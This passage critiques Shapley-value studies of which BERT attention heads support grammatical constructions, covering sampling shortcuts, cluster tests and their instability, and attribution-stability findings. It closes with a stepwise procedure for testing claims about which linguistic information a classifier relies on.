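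The researchers froze BERT's weights and trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to those weights. They argue that adapters only emphasise information already in the model. But adapters change the model's computations, and the classifier was trained on 800 pairs with every construction. Repeating the analysis on a BERT with random weights would show how much of the result depends on pretraining.

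The worth of a coalition is the classifier's accuracy on 100 new pairs with one construction, so each construction has its own list of 144 Shapley values. There are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ coalitions, so Fekete and Bjerva had to sample orders in which to switch off the heads. One of their two other shortcuts is to abandon an order once fewer than half of the heads remain. This leaves out the small coalitions, which account for half of the weight in a true Shapley value. The omission matters little if the classifier is already at chance by then, but otherwise the results describe only what a head adds to a mostly intact network.

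The other shortcut is to stop sampling a head once its sign is clear. After $t$ samples with mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the true mean $\mu$ satisfies

$$|\hat\mu - \mu| \le \sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{t}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the range of possible contributions. Sampling stops when the right-hand side is smaller than $|\hat\mu|$. Fekete and Bjerva set $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, so the last term is $10.2/t$. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.50 when all heads are off. The average head is then worth 0.40/144 = 0.0028, and the rule needs about 3,700 samples even if its contribution never varies. Fekete and Bjerva don't report how many they drew. The rule also establishes only whether a head helps or harms, while their next step depends on the size of the values.

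### Do the heads form grammatical subnetworks?

Fekete and Bjerva grouped the 67 constructions into ten clusters by the similarity of their Shapley values across the heads. Six clusters are recognisable in both models. To test the BERT versions of these six, they removed the ten most valuable heads for one construction (7% of all heads) and measured the change in accuracy on every construction. If a cluster corresponds to a subnetwork, accuracy should fall more on constructions inside the cluster than on those outside it.

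| BERT cluster | Example of what it covers | t-statistic | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | What "himself" can refer to | −8.72 | < 0.001 |
| Filler-gap | "Who" linked to a later gap in the sentence | −4.89 | < 0.001 |
| Negative polarity | Where "ever" can occur | −4.81 | < 0.001 |
| Quantifiers | "At most" after "no" | −2.05 | 0.11 |
| "Wh" vs "that" | "Knew what" against "knew that" | −1.86 | 0.16 |
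| Islands | "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" | 1.00 | 0.33 |

A negative t-statistic means a larger drop in accuracy inside the cluster. Three clusters pass the test. Two of the others contain only two constructions each, which is too few to learn much from. The island cluster has five, but accuracy on them fell slightly less when the heads came from the same cluster.

The test's design partly favors success, because the clusters group constructions with similar head values, whose top heads tend to overlap, and because the losses inside a cluster include those from removing a construction's own top heads. When Fekete and Bjerva repeated the test with 125 random clusters, only two gave a significant difference, so removing a construction's own heads does not by itself explain the three results. However, the random clusters do not control for the overlap in top heads. The test does confirm that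 the Shapley values partly predict the effect of removing ten heads together, which is not guaranteed when heads interact.

It is less clear that the shared heads handle grammar. The examples of all seven negative polarity constructions contain "ever", and the binding constructions use many words like "himself" and "themselves". Heads that respond to these words would produce the same clusters. One could test this by adding constructions with "any" or "yet", which follow similar rules, and checking whether they depend on the same heads.

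The clusters are also unstable. Fekete and Bjerva repeated the clustering 100 times and measured purity, the share of constructions that end up in the matching cluster.

| Compared with | BERT, repeated runs | RoBERTa, repeated runs | Random clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported BERT clusters | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| The reported RoBERTa clusters | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.29 |

All the repeated runs agree with the reported clusters far better than random clusters do, so the values have some structure. But about half of the constructions change cluster when the same BERT values go through the procedure again. BERT's clusters match RoBERTa's about as well as they match those from a repeated BERT run, so it is hard to tell which differences between the two models are real.

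One BERT cluster contains 25 of the 67 constructions, from nine grammatical categories. It includes all eight constructions for agreement between determiners and nouns, and most of those for verbs and their objects. RoBERTa has no similarly broad cluster. Fekete and Bjerva suggest that RoBERTa learned more grammar because it was trained on ten times as much text, but the models also differ in other ways.

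The study shows that three groups of constructions depend on certain heads in BERT more than other constructions do. This is weaker than evidence for separate subnetworks, which would require that removing one set of heads disables one phenomenon and largely spares the rest, while removing another set does the reverse. Accuracy also falls almost in a straight line as more top heads are removed, so there is no obvious point where a subnetwork ends. Fekete and Bjerva acknowledge that some of the loss may come from setting the heads' outputs to zero, which does not happen in normal operation. Replacing a head's output with its average over many sentences would be a gentler way to remove it.

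### A procedure for checking a claim

Word values can be consistent between classifiers without showing which words the classifiers rely on. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT on four sentiment data sets and compared four attribution methods, none of them based on Shapley values. For each method, they correlated the word values from two classifiers with different random starts and found correlations of 0.73 to 0.91. One method, which traces attention weights, had correlations of 0.73 to 0.85, but deleting the words it ranked highest lowered accuracy only slightly more than deleting random words. A check therefore has to measure both the stability of the values and the effect on predictions of deleting high-ranked words.

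For a claim that a BERT classifier relies on some kind of linguistic information, the following steps are a reasonable minimum:

1. **State the claim.** Decide whether the property is supposed to be readable, useful for training, influential or used, and which result would count against it.
2. **Repeat the estimate.** Use new sampling seeds and, if possible, retrained classifiers. Report how much the linguistic result changes, not only the individual values.
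3. **Remove the top players.** Do this on new sentences, and compare the loss with that from removing equally many random players of similar frequency.
4. **Run a control without the property.** For syntax, this could be a classifier based on word counts. For knowledge from pretraining, it could be a BERT with random weights.
5. **Change only the property.** Edit test sentences accordingly, and include edits that should make no difference.
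6. **Intervene on the vectors if the claim is about use.** Change or erase the property, train a new probe to confirm that the intervention worked, and check that probes for related properties still give the same results. Compare the effect with that of removing equally many random directions.

If the claim is about training data, a retraining experiment should replace the last two steps. For example, to test whether passive sentences help an idiom classifier, a researcher could build two training sets with the same expressions, topics and number of sentences, but rewrite the passive sentences as active ones in one of them.
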